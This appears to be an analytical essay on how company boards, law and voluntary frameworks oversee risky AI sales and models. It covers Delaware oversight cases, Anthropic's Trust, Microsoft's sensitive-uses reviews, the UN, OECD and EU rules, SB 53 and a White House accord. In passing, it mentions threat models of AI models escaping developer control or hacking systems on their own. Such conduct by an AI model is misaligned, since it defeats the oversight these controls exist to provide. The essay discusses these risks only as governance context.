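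The bar for holding directors liable for poor oversight is high partly because few sensible people would join a board if ordinary mistakes could cost them their own money. Many Delaware companies have charters that excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but no charter can excuse disloyalty. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court treated the oversight duty as part of the duty of loyalty, so a director who loses an oversight case may have to pay personally.

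Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company. They usually have to persuade the court first that the board can't decide impartially whether to bring the claim itself. People whom the company has injured can't sue under this duty unless they own its shares.

### Blue Bell's ice cream

In 2015, listeria in products from Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest US ice cream makers, killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and came close to bankruptcy, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and two officers. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it in June 2019.

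Marchand had obtained the company's board records, which showed that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received worrying test results in the two years before the outbreak, but the minutes contained no sign that they had told the directors.

Blue Bell argued that it had safety manuals, that government inspectors visited its plants and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, rejected this argument because, although manuals and inspections might show that Blue Bell's staff were trying to follow the rules, the directors had no system of their own for learning whether the ice cream was safe. Food safety was "mission critical" because Blue Bell was a "monoline company" that made only ice cream. Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019),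 in *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*, thought this might sound like a truism.

The ruling assumed that Marchand's allegations were true and allowed the case to continue, without deciding whether the directors were liable. The parties settled for $60 million the following year. The ruling gave shareholders a way to bring a claim without proving that directors had ignored a particular warning. If a risk is central enough and the board has no means of hearing about it, a court may infer bad faith.

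### Boeing and McDonald's

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors received no regular reports on it. The complaint also said that after the first crash, in October 2018, the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the shareholders pursue their claims that the board had no safety reporting system and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

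Boeing's managers sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but they chose when to do so and what to say. Zurn did not accept this as a substitute for reports that the board itself required. OpenAI's directors had similarly relied on Altman to choose what to tell them and when.

Boeing was also less dependent on one product line than Blue Bell, since it sold military aircraft and satellites as well. But passenger planes brought in more than half of its revenue, so the ruling does not show what happens when the dangerous product is a sideline.

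In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day. McDonald's shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed staff himself. Laster ruled that officers must also set up reporting systems and pass on warnings, normally within their own area, though a particularly glaring warning might oblige them to speak up about a problem outside it. The shareholders still lost in March, when Laster found that the directors had responded to the harassment problem once they knew of it and dismissed the rest of the case.

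Officers matter more than directors for small deals because officers are much closer to those deals. As Meson reads the McDonald's ruling, a general counsel can't approve a supplier's contract and then never check what the supplier does. The same reasoning might apply to an officer who approves a sale to a sensitive customer. It is less clear how far down the company the duty goes, because the manager of a local sales office, for example, may not be an officer of the parent company.

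### A small business in a large company

If directors mainly have to watch the risks at the centre of a company's business, they may have no duty to monitor a small but dangerous line in a diversified company. Microsoft's directors could easily have forgotten, or never known, that ICE was a GitHub customer, whereas Blue Bell's directors could not plausibly have overlooked ice cream, because it was the company's main business.

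Meson's reading supports this concern. An AI system is mission critical to a company if it affects a risk "core to its business or compliance obligations", not merely because it might produce something harmful. Software that looks for money laundering is mission critical to a bank, and content moderation is mission critical to a social network. By that standard, a talking bear built on GPT-4o would be mission critical to FoloToy but not to OpenAI, where it would account for a negligible share of revenue.

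Directors also have an incentive not to hear about problems, because their duty to act on warnings applies only to warnings that reach them. If a minor business never reports to the board, and the board has no particular duty to make it report, the directors are legally safer than if someone had told them about a problem there.

But importance under the doctrine does not depend on revenue, and at least one Delaware case involved a tiny business. AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor with revenue of about $120 billion in 2014, owned an Alabama pharmacy that filled syringes for cancer patients. The pharmacy pooled the drug left over in vials to make extra syringes, without registering with the Food and Drug Administration. The group eventually paid $885 million in criminal and civil penalties. In *Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou* (2020), the Court of Chancery let shareholders sue the directors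 despite the pharmacy's size. The directors had allegedly ignored a critical outside report, a former executive's whistleblower lawsuit and a subpoena. However, the pharmacy was breaking drug safety laws, which were central to the whole group, and warnings had reached the board.

Walmart is a less extreme example. Pharmacies bring in a minority of its sales, but in 2023 Laster let part of a lawsuit over its handling of opioid prescriptions continue. Shareholders claimed that Walmart's leaders knew it had not kept a 2011 promise to the Drug Enforcement Administration to improve its controls.

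Despite its long list of customers, a company like Anthropic or OpenAI also resembles Blue Bell, because it sells a few models to everyone, much as Blue Bell sold everyone the same ice cream. A carton was worth only a few dollars, but nobody argued that it was too cheap for the board to care about. The directors needed a way to learn that cartons were making people ill. If a model's safety is the central risk, misuse by a customer who pays $1,500 a month is part of that risk.

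This argument is persuasive for AI developers but weaker for Microsoft or Alphabet, where models are one business among many. It is also stronger for faults in the model, such as explicit conversations with children, than for a customer who uses a working product to do something cruel. Company law therefore seems to leave a gap for a small, lawful sale by a diversified company, at least until somebody tells the board about the sale.

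### Harm that breaks no law

Illegality may matter more than size. Caremark, Blue Bell, Boeing, AmerisourceBergen and Walmart all operated under detailed safety or healthcare rules. Delaware judges can fairly easily call directors disloyal for knowingly letting a company break the law, but they are much more reluctant to second-guess directors who let it take a lawful risk, even a foolish one.

The Court of Chancery considered this difference in a 2022 case about SolarWinds, a software company. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its products, and as many as 18,000 customers downloaded it. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company. But the hackers were outsiders, and the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law. The full board had allegedly gone about two years without hearing a report on cybersecurity,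 although two of its committees were responsible for it. Glasscock called the oversight inadequate in some respects but found no bad faith. He dismissed the case, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal.

Most of the contracts that caused trouble at Google, GitHub and Siemens were lawful too. Unit 8200 broke Microsoft's terms of service, but a customer's breach of contract does not mean Microsoft broke the law. A shareholder would not have had a promising claim under Delaware law in any of these cases, even if the sums had been a thousand times larger.

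Legislators can change this by making a harm illegal. Once California's moratorium on chatbot toys begins, the moral risk of making them will become a compliance risk. A toy maker's directors would then need a way to know whether the company was obeying the ban. The moratorium does not cover the AI company that supplies the toy's AI, so that company's directors would have less reason to worry.

### Why boards don't read contracts

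Directors have a good defence against the complaint that they never saw a particular contract. Suppose a board meets eight times a year for six hours each time, and the company signs 10,000 contracts a year. Even if the directors did nothing else, they would have about 17 seconds for each contract. They would catch almost no problems, and managers could later use the board's approval as an excuse.

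Directors who approved individual sales would also be poor judges of the managers who proposed them, because they would share the managers' interest in defending the decision. Delaware law allows directors to rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts, and nobody expected Blue Bell's directors to test the ice cream themselves.

The defence is sound for contracts, but it doesn't excuse a board from asking for reports about a type of risk. A page listing new military, police and intelligence customers, and any complaints about them, would take minutes to read. But the law doesn't require that page. Allen wrote in *Caremark* that the amount of detail in a reporting system is a matter of business judgement. A board could decide in good faith to hear only about large contracts, and a court would probably defer to that decision unless it left the board uninformed about one of the company's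 central risks.

### What companies disclose about AI oversight

More boards now say they oversee AI. The accounting firm EY reviewed the 2025 filings of Fortune 100 companies and found that 48% mentioned AI risk as part of the board's oversight, up from 16% the year before. The share that had assigned AI to at least one board committee rose from 11% to 40%.

These figures show that directors have agreed in writing to oversee AI, which makes it harder for them to say later that it was someone else's responsibility. They don't show how often a committee discusses AI or what managers tell it. SolarWinds could truthfully have reported that two committees oversaw cybersecurity. Part of the increase may reflect lawyers' advice, since a named committee is useful evidence against a claim that the board had no system.

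Most large companies buy AI instead of selling it, so their boards may be watching for leaked data or biased hiring software rather than for what customers do. *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a guide for boards by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, concentrates on suppliers. It recommends regular reports on high-risk suppliers and approval thresholds based on how the company will use a tool and how sensitive the data are. It also warns that a supplier can add AI to an existing service without triggering a new review. An AI company could apply much of this advice to its customers.

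### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has disclosed more than most AI companies about who decides what. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This allows directors to turn down profitable work, but the people affected cannot enforce this duty, as the company conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

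The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to provide some of the missing accountability. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The Trust elects four of the seven directors. The general shareholder vote decides the other three seats, and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of that vote.

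| Matter | Who has a say, according to published accounts |
|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Management decides case by case after staff assess it; a board safety and risk committee helps oversee model safety |
| Whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Going ahead mainly because other companies' AI already poses the risk | The board and the Trust must both approve the risk report |
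| Transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else | The Trust gets advance notice |
| Day-to-day management and strategy | The Trust has no authority |

The first three rows are based on Sharma (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The row on transfers comes from loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*, and the last row comes from Popular AI (2026), *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

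Blue Bell and Boeing lacked a body like Anthropic's safety and risk committee, so shareholders would struggle to argue that Anthropic's directors had made no attempt at oversight. It is harder to judge whether the directors would stop something. In early October, before the listing, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors in Trust seats and three others, and loops noted that the chief executive could break a tie.

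Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He considered the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership partly supports him. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, had founded an AI safety research group, but the four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees may still choose good directors, which is their main job.

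Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the arrangement. Sharma reported that an investor or group can enforce the Trust's terms in court only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but their shares have no general vote and so apparently would not count. Shareholders below the threshold can still use other legal remedies, including an ordinary oversight claim.

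None of the rules in the table depends on revenue, but they mostly concern models and catastrophic risks. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in "ordinary commercial strategy". Selling an already released model to a police force or a toy maker would normally count as ordinary business. Under the published rules, the directors would learn of such a sale only if a manager decided to tell them or they had asked to hear about such customers.

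## Review rules that look at harm instead of revenue

Anthropic's directors would reliably hear about a sale to a police force only if somebody had decided beforehand that such sales matter. Setting a harm-based trigger for review makes that decision. Microsoft has used one since 2019, and governments and international bodies have written others. None of them depends on a deal's value, although some depend on the company's size. Some are based on what a customer plans to do and others on what a model can do, and this difference largely determines which deals each one misses.

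### Microsoft's three triggers

Microsoft's staff must report an AI project for what the company calls a sensitive-uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously harm people in any of three ways. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of each:

1. It could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets health care first might.
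2. It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. The example is a safety alert system in a factory.
3. It could restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras in public spaces might if they made it harder for people to assemble.

A salesperson can't avoid the review by pointing out that the product's purpose is innocent, because the triggers include foreseeable misuse. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other organisations, explains that the triggers are for staff who deal with customers as well as for engineers.

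Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs the reviews. Its team includes engineers, lawyers and social scientists, and can call on a panel of colleagues who know about human rights, privacy and security, according to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. A Microsoft witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the reviewers decide "whether we can move forward", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A council above them, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets every quarter. The company's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board, though the directors may hear more about the programme's progress than about individual customers.

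The team received more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, or nearly two per working day. That was almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it had handled since 2019. About 135 of the year's cases, nearly 30%, were systems built for particular customers. About a fifth of those were in health care and life sciences and a tenth in financial services, which leaves roughly 90 in other fields. The figures don't show how many of the 90 were for armies, police forces or immigration agencies, or how often the reviewers said no.

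Many reviews end with conditions. One case in the 2025 report was Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The reviewers worried that it might include findings that were not in the rest of the report. The product team left the tool off by default and blocked drafts from entering a patient's record until a radiologist approved them. This is probably a better result than a refusal, but it works because Microsoft controls the design. A reviewer has fewer ways to change a finished product that an agency wants to buy as it is.

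### A police force that wanted face scans

In 2019, Smith said Microsoft had refused to sell face recognition to a California law enforcement agency, which wanted it in officers' cars and body cameras to check everyone they stopped against a database of suspects. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*, Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities more often than other people because the system had learned mostly from pictures of white men. Smith also said the company had declined to put face recognition on cameras in a foreign capital but had agreed to supply it to an American prison.

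On its training page, Microsoft gives a milder account of what is apparently the same police request. The working group that handled sensitive uses at the time considered each of the customer's proposed uses separately and would not support face scans during traffic stops, which it called "premature". Microsoft explained the problems to the customer, who dropped the idea. The review changed the outcome whether Microsoft refused the request or persuaded the customer to withdraw it, and the reasons Microsoft gave had nothing to do with the size of the deal.

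Microsoft later turned much of that decision into a general rule. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported in 2024 that the company had barred police forces everywhere from using its Azure OpenAI service for real-time face recognition on body or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings. A written ban takes less work than a review because salespeople don't have to ask each time, and it also applies to customers who never speak to a salesperson. But Microsoft still has to notice when someone breaks it, which took years in the case of Unit 8200.

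The sensitive-uses review has two gaps. It covers AI, so a server for storing code or a large amount of cloud storage might not trigger it, even if the customer is worrying. (Microsoft has a separate check for national security contracts, which it was revising in 2026.) The review also depends on someone inside the company to report the case. The employees who know most about a sensitive customer may be the ones trying to win its business, and a reporting rule they can ignore without consequences won't remove that conflict of interest.

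### How the UN principles rank harm

Microsoft's triggers determine which projects need a review, but a company with hundreds of cases also needs to know which to review first. The most widely used method for setting that order comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles apply to companies of every size, though they are not a treaty and carry no penalties.

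Under the principles, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should begin with the most severe, or with those that a delay would make impossible to repair. Severity has three parts:

- **Scale** is how grave the harm is for each person.
- **Scope** is how many people it affects.
- **Irremediability** is how far anyone can put the victims back in the position they were in before.

Suppose a supermarket chain pays $5 million a year for a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong opening hours, and a small police force pays $20,000 for a face-matching tool whose errors lead to a few wrongful arrests.

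| Test | Supermarket chatbot | Police face matching |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A wasted journey | Days in a cell, perhaps a lost job |
| Scope | A million shoppers | A few people a year |
| Irremediability | The shop corrects the hours | The police can release people but can't give them back the time |

The police tool should come first, although the supermarket pays 250 times as much and its errors affect far more people. A harm can count as severe without failing all three tests. A reviewer who counted only the people affected would wrongly put the supermarket first.

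The UN principles also treat probability differently from the securities law test in *Basic v. Levinson*, which multiplies the probability of an event by its magnitude for the company. The principles measure magnitude by the harm to victims, and a sufficiently grave harm can take priority even when it is fairly unlikely. This is sensible for harms like wrongful imprisonment, but it makes the ranking less precise. There is no formula for weighing one ruined life against a million small annoyances, so two honest reviewers could disagree, and a company that wanted a particular answer could probably find an argument for it.

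### Flagging a sale without slowing the rest

The UN principles do not tell a sales department what to do day to day. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, gives much more specific guidance in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance uses the same three parts of severity, adds likelihood, and gives examples from AI. One example of a grave harm is a system that tracks the movements and daily habits of a group of people so that someone can act against them. The guidance also lists a chatbot that recommends self-harm as an example of an irreversible harm.

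A company that sells general-purpose AI may have hundreds or thousands of customers, and the OECD accepts that nobody can study every one closely. It suggests first finding the areas where harm is most likely to be serious, considering who the users are, such as law enforcement or intelligence agencies, and where they are, such as in conflict zones. The company can then use a short questionnaire to pick out systems that need a fuller check.

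For sales in particular, it recommends a way to flag risky deals "without unnecessarily encumbering low-risk sales". In practice this would work roughly as follows:

1. The company writes down what makes a sale high-risk.
2. It trains sales staff to recognise those signs, and takes responsible conduct into account when it sets their incentives.
3. Someone carries out further checks on a flagged sale before the company approves it.
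4. Resellers accept the same requirements in their contracts, get training and have a way to report risks back.

The OECD points out that companies can build reviews for harm into the checks they already run for export controls and sanctions, which addresses much of the complaint about cost. A company that screens a $500 order against a list of banned buyers already accepts that some small sales need checking.

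The fourth step is unusual because most of the other rules here barely cover resellers like the one between GitHub and ICE. Under the OECD's approach, a maker that sells through a reseller would still be responsible for asking, although the answers might well be less reliable.

The guidance also bears on Nat Friedman's argument that GitHub only makes a tool. The OECD imagines a company that sells software for monitoring workers, which can flag staff who often speak negatively about their employer. One buyer, reportedly fined for union-busting and for monitoring workers without consent, uses it to help decide whom to dismiss. The OECD considers that the software company contributed to the harm, because the intended use was likely to hurt people and the buyer's record made harm more likely. The case is different if a university gets the same software for a research study and then secretly monitors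 its own employees, because the seller could not reasonably have foreseen that use.

So the seller is expected to consider both the product and the buyer. It is less clear what the seller should do when a harmless product goes to a buyer with a troubling record, which is how critics would describe GitHub's sale to ICE. The OECD does not count minor or trivial contributions to harm, and reasonable people could disagree about whether storing a buyer's code falls into that category.

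Companies decide for themselves how to apply this guidance. Governments that follow the OECD's broader guidelines for multinational companies run offices called National Contact Points, which hear complaints and try to mediate but can't fine anyone. The OECD also tells companies to reassess their risks when something significant changes, such as a new product, country or business relationship. Its examples don't include a customer's rapidly growing use of a service, though a careful company would surely count it.

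### Impact materiality in Europe

"Not financially material" would have been an incomplete answer under European reporting rules. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which the EU adopted in 2022, introduced double materiality, which requires a company to report on a subject if it is material in either of two ways. Financial materiality covers the subject's possible effects on the company's finances. Impact materiality covers the company's effects on people and the environment, including through its products and business relationships.

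The reporting standards judge a harmful impact by its scale, its scope and how hard it is to remedy, and also by its likelihood if it has not yet happened. For a possible human rights harm, severity takes precedence over likelihood. Capgemini's American subsidiary brought in 0.4% of group revenue, which is easy to dismiss on financial grounds, but the effect on people whom the subsidiary helped ICE to find would have to be judged separately.

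The EU has since limited its reporting requirement to larger companies. The European Commission proposed the cuts in early 2025, and EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on the main terms that December. The revised directive, completed in early 2026, covers companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in net annual turnover. It can also cover large groups from outside Europe because of their European business. The negotiators kept double materiality, so companies as large as Siemens and Capgemini still have to consider their effects on people, and company size does not determine which harms they may leave out.

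Impact materiality is a weak check on individual deals. Managers make the assessment, an outside auditor reviews it to a limited extent, and the company publishes the result after the year ends. The assessment covers broad subjects, such as effects on consumers or local communities, so it might never name a particular contract. It could still help indirectly, because a company that has publicly called surveillance a material impact will find it awkward to have no way of identifying surveillance customers.

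A related law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires the largest companies to look for harm and prevent it, but on the sales side it mainly covers firms that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. It mostly leaves out what the final customer does with the product, and for software and AI, that is where most of the harm in these cases occurred.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

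The EU AI Act of 2024 is more direct. It bans a few practices and lists uses that count as high-risk, including:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education and employment
- access to essential services such as credit and public benefits
- policing, migration and border control
- courts and elections

A company that supplies a system for one of these uses has to manage the system's risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. These duties apply whatever the price, because the Act counts a product as on the market whether the supplier charges for it or gives it away.

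For most uses on the list, suppliers check their own compliance, and regulators can fine them later. Unless its system profiles people, a supplier may also conclude that the system is not high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow clerical task. There is little record of results yet. The main duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.

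The Act has two limits that matter for these deals. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, however dangerous they are. It also initially judges a system's risk by the purpose its supplier intends. If a customer puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, the customer normally takes on the supplier's duties. This is fair to an AI company that could not have known about the use, but it also gives the company less reason to check how customers use its systems.

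A list of high-risk uses is quicker to apply than a general test of severity, because a salesperson can check it in a minute. But lists go out of date quickly. The OECD's list, drawn partly from the EU AI Act, includes mental health advice and companionship for minors. The Act's list includes neither, and whether a talking toy counts as high-risk depends on separate product safety rules.

### Frameworks that start from what a model can do

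The leading AI developers have safety frameworks that mostly base review on the harm a model could do rather than the revenue it brings in. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company tests a new model for dangerous abilities. If the model reaches a set level, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before continuing development.

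The table leaves out many details. The OpenAI row follows the version of April 2025 and the Google DeepMind row that of September 2025.

| Developer | Abilities it tests for include | Who decides | What happens if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic may go ahead, with approval from the board and the Trust |
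| OpenAI | Help with biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | The chief executive or someone he appoints, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but must say so publicly |
| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons and cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research | Google's internal governance bodies | Its approach may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections |

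These frameworks have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, because the company could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on its own. Neither company withheld its model, but both added protections before they had proof of danger, which is what a good trigger should make a company do.

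The last column of the table shows that all three companies have left themselves room to do less if competitors do less. One argument for this is that a careful company that falls far behind may have little influence on how the technology develops. But the exceptions would apply just when commercial pressure was strongest. Anthropic at least requires approval from people other than its managers.

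For small deals, the larger problem is that the frameworks sort models by ability, so a customer's new use of an already approved model will not usually start a review. Even OpenAI's rule on major changes to an existing model would not trigger a review when a toy maker puts GPT-4o into a teddy bear, because neither the model nor the way OpenAI offers it has changed.

The harms these frameworks cover are also enormous. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. No harm to customers or victims in the toy tests comes close to that, and neither would the wrongful deportation of a family. In the UN's terms, the frameworks put great weight on scope, so a harm that is grave and permanent for a few people doesn't reach the threshold.

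The developers set rules about use in separate usage policies, which ban some uses but don't require anyone to review a permitted use before it starts. Microsoft is unusual in reviewing both uses and model capabilities. Alongside its sensitive-uses review, it has a Frontier Governance Framework for models whose abilities could threaten national security or public safety. It updated the framework in early 2026 to cover manipulation and loss of control in more detail. Google's AI principles and the ethics reviews that went with them also covered uses, as does the committee Siemens created to stop sensitive projects.

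Reviewing models by what they can do is more manageable than reviewing customers, because a developer releases only a few important models a year and can study each one for weeks, but may gain thousands of customers in a day. If a model can't explain how to make a nerve agent, it doesn't matter which customer asks. The method fails when the model works as intended but the customer's purpose is harmful.

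### California's revenue line

California turned part of this approach into law in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most powerful systems.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The definition doesn't depend on how much the model earns, so it covers free models as well as expensive ones.

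The law places heavier duties on developers with more revenue. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish certain information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

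This use of revenue is easier to defend than its use in an approval table, because the legislators used it to judge which companies could afford the paperwork, not how dangerous a model was. Because affiliates' revenue also counts, a rich group can't avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a new company could still raise billions of dollars from investors, train a very powerful model and earn almost nothing. It would escape the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

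A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The law may therefore depend more on publicity than on fines. The state is due to start publishing yearly summaries of the incident reports in 2027, which should give outsiders a first record of the problems found under the rules.

Like the company frameworks, SB 53 would miss most harm from a talking toy or a surveillance contract, because that harm would hardly ever meet the law's definition of catastrophe. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which the frameworks do not, and so leaves out much of what ICE and the Pentagon might do with a model.

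### Auditors under the White House accord

The newest rules are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the two-page text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

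1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, as well as models that hack into systems on their own.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
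4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, which some reports list as xAI and others as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and that the companies will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Mascellino wrote that Trump called the accord morally binding,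 but it creates no legal requirements.

The fourth layer could make directors less dependent on the chief executive than OpenAI's directors were on Sam Altman, because they would also hear from the people who run the controls and from an outside auditor. A breach like the Indian test of GPT-4 would then be less likely to go unreported. How much less likely depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone publishes the findings, and the four layers don't specify any of these.

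The accord's controls still concern what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, so an auditor could confirm that every control works without looking at a list of customers. A company could change this without renegotiating anything by including sensitive customers and uses in the minimum standards it has to write by the end of January. The auditor could then check those customers and uses against the standards, and the board committee would get the results.

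## What the cases share, and review triggers that would have caught them

Adding sensitive customers to a company's standards will help only if those standards match how deals have got through, which varies considerably.

| Case | Sum | Sales route | Who knew, and when | What brought it to light | Is small size shown to have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and ICE | Under $200,000 | Reseller | Sales staff; leaders by August 2019 | A leaked memo | Possibly in 2016, not in 2019 |
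| Siemens and Adani | €18 million | Direct | Sales staff; the chief executive after signing | Campaigners | Yes, by the chief executive's account |
| Capgemini and ICE | $4.8 million at first, $365.8 million ceiling | Separate subsidiary | The subsidiary; Paris says it learned in January 2026 | Journalists and a research group | No, separation explains more |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Hundreds of millions of dollars expected over five years | Direct, through a local office | The chief executive met the customer in 2021; engineers knew more by 2022 | Leaked documents | No |
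| Google and Maven | $9 million to $15 million at first | Contractor | Google Cloud executives by September 2017 | Journalists | No |
| Google's classified agreement | Contract worth up to $200 million | Amendment to a direct contract | Leaders and many staff before the news broke | Journalists | No |
| OpenAI and FoloToy | Unknown, probably small | Unknown, possibly self-service | No sign that anyone senior knew before November 2025 | A consumer group's tests | Plausible, not shown |
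| GPT-4 test in India | Nothing | Microsoft's own product | Microsoft staff in 2022; OpenAI's directors afterwards | An employee's question to a director | No |

Siemens and FoloToy are the best examples of deals that senior people did not see. On 15 December 2019, five days after Siemens signed the signalling order, Kaeser promised to look into it, ThePrint reported. Capgemini's headquarters also did not see its subsidiary's contract, if Ezzat's account is right, but the subsidiary's managers knew what they were bidding for. GitHub's original sale in 2016 may be another example.

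Senior people saw and accepted GitHub's renewal, Maven, Google's classified agreement and the Unit 8200 project. Microsoft's leaders knew that Unit 8200 was a customer, though not what it stored. Only the Indian test skipped a review that should have taken place.

No formal review exposed any of the eight cases. Even GitHub published Friedman's memo only after a campaigner posted a leaked copy on Twitter, according to *Here’s How Github Justifies Making Money from ICE* (Shaw, 2019).

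### Too small to notice, or too lucrative to stop

Some of these deals may instead have gone ahead because they were worth too much to somebody. VentureBeat (2018) reported that Google had competed with Amazon for its place on Maven and hoped it would lead to much larger contracts. Microsoft's executives had similar hopes for the deal with Unit 8200.

The most detailed evidence that revenue can hold back a safety team comes from advertising. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in an article reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to one document, the team that vetted suspect advertisers could not take actions in the first half of 2025 that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue:

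0.0015 × $90 billion = $135 million

That allowance also had to cover honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. Even if the team made no mistakes, it could have blocked ads worth only about 4% of that before reaching the limit. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

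Meta was also more lenient with big spenders. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 without losing access. This is the opposite of what we would expect if small customers escaped scrutiny because they were small.

In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly through protected Chinese agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts that brought in $2.8 million a month, and first checked that the colleagues responsible for ad growth would not object. Stone said these figures were not final and that Meta later removed many dozens of accounts.

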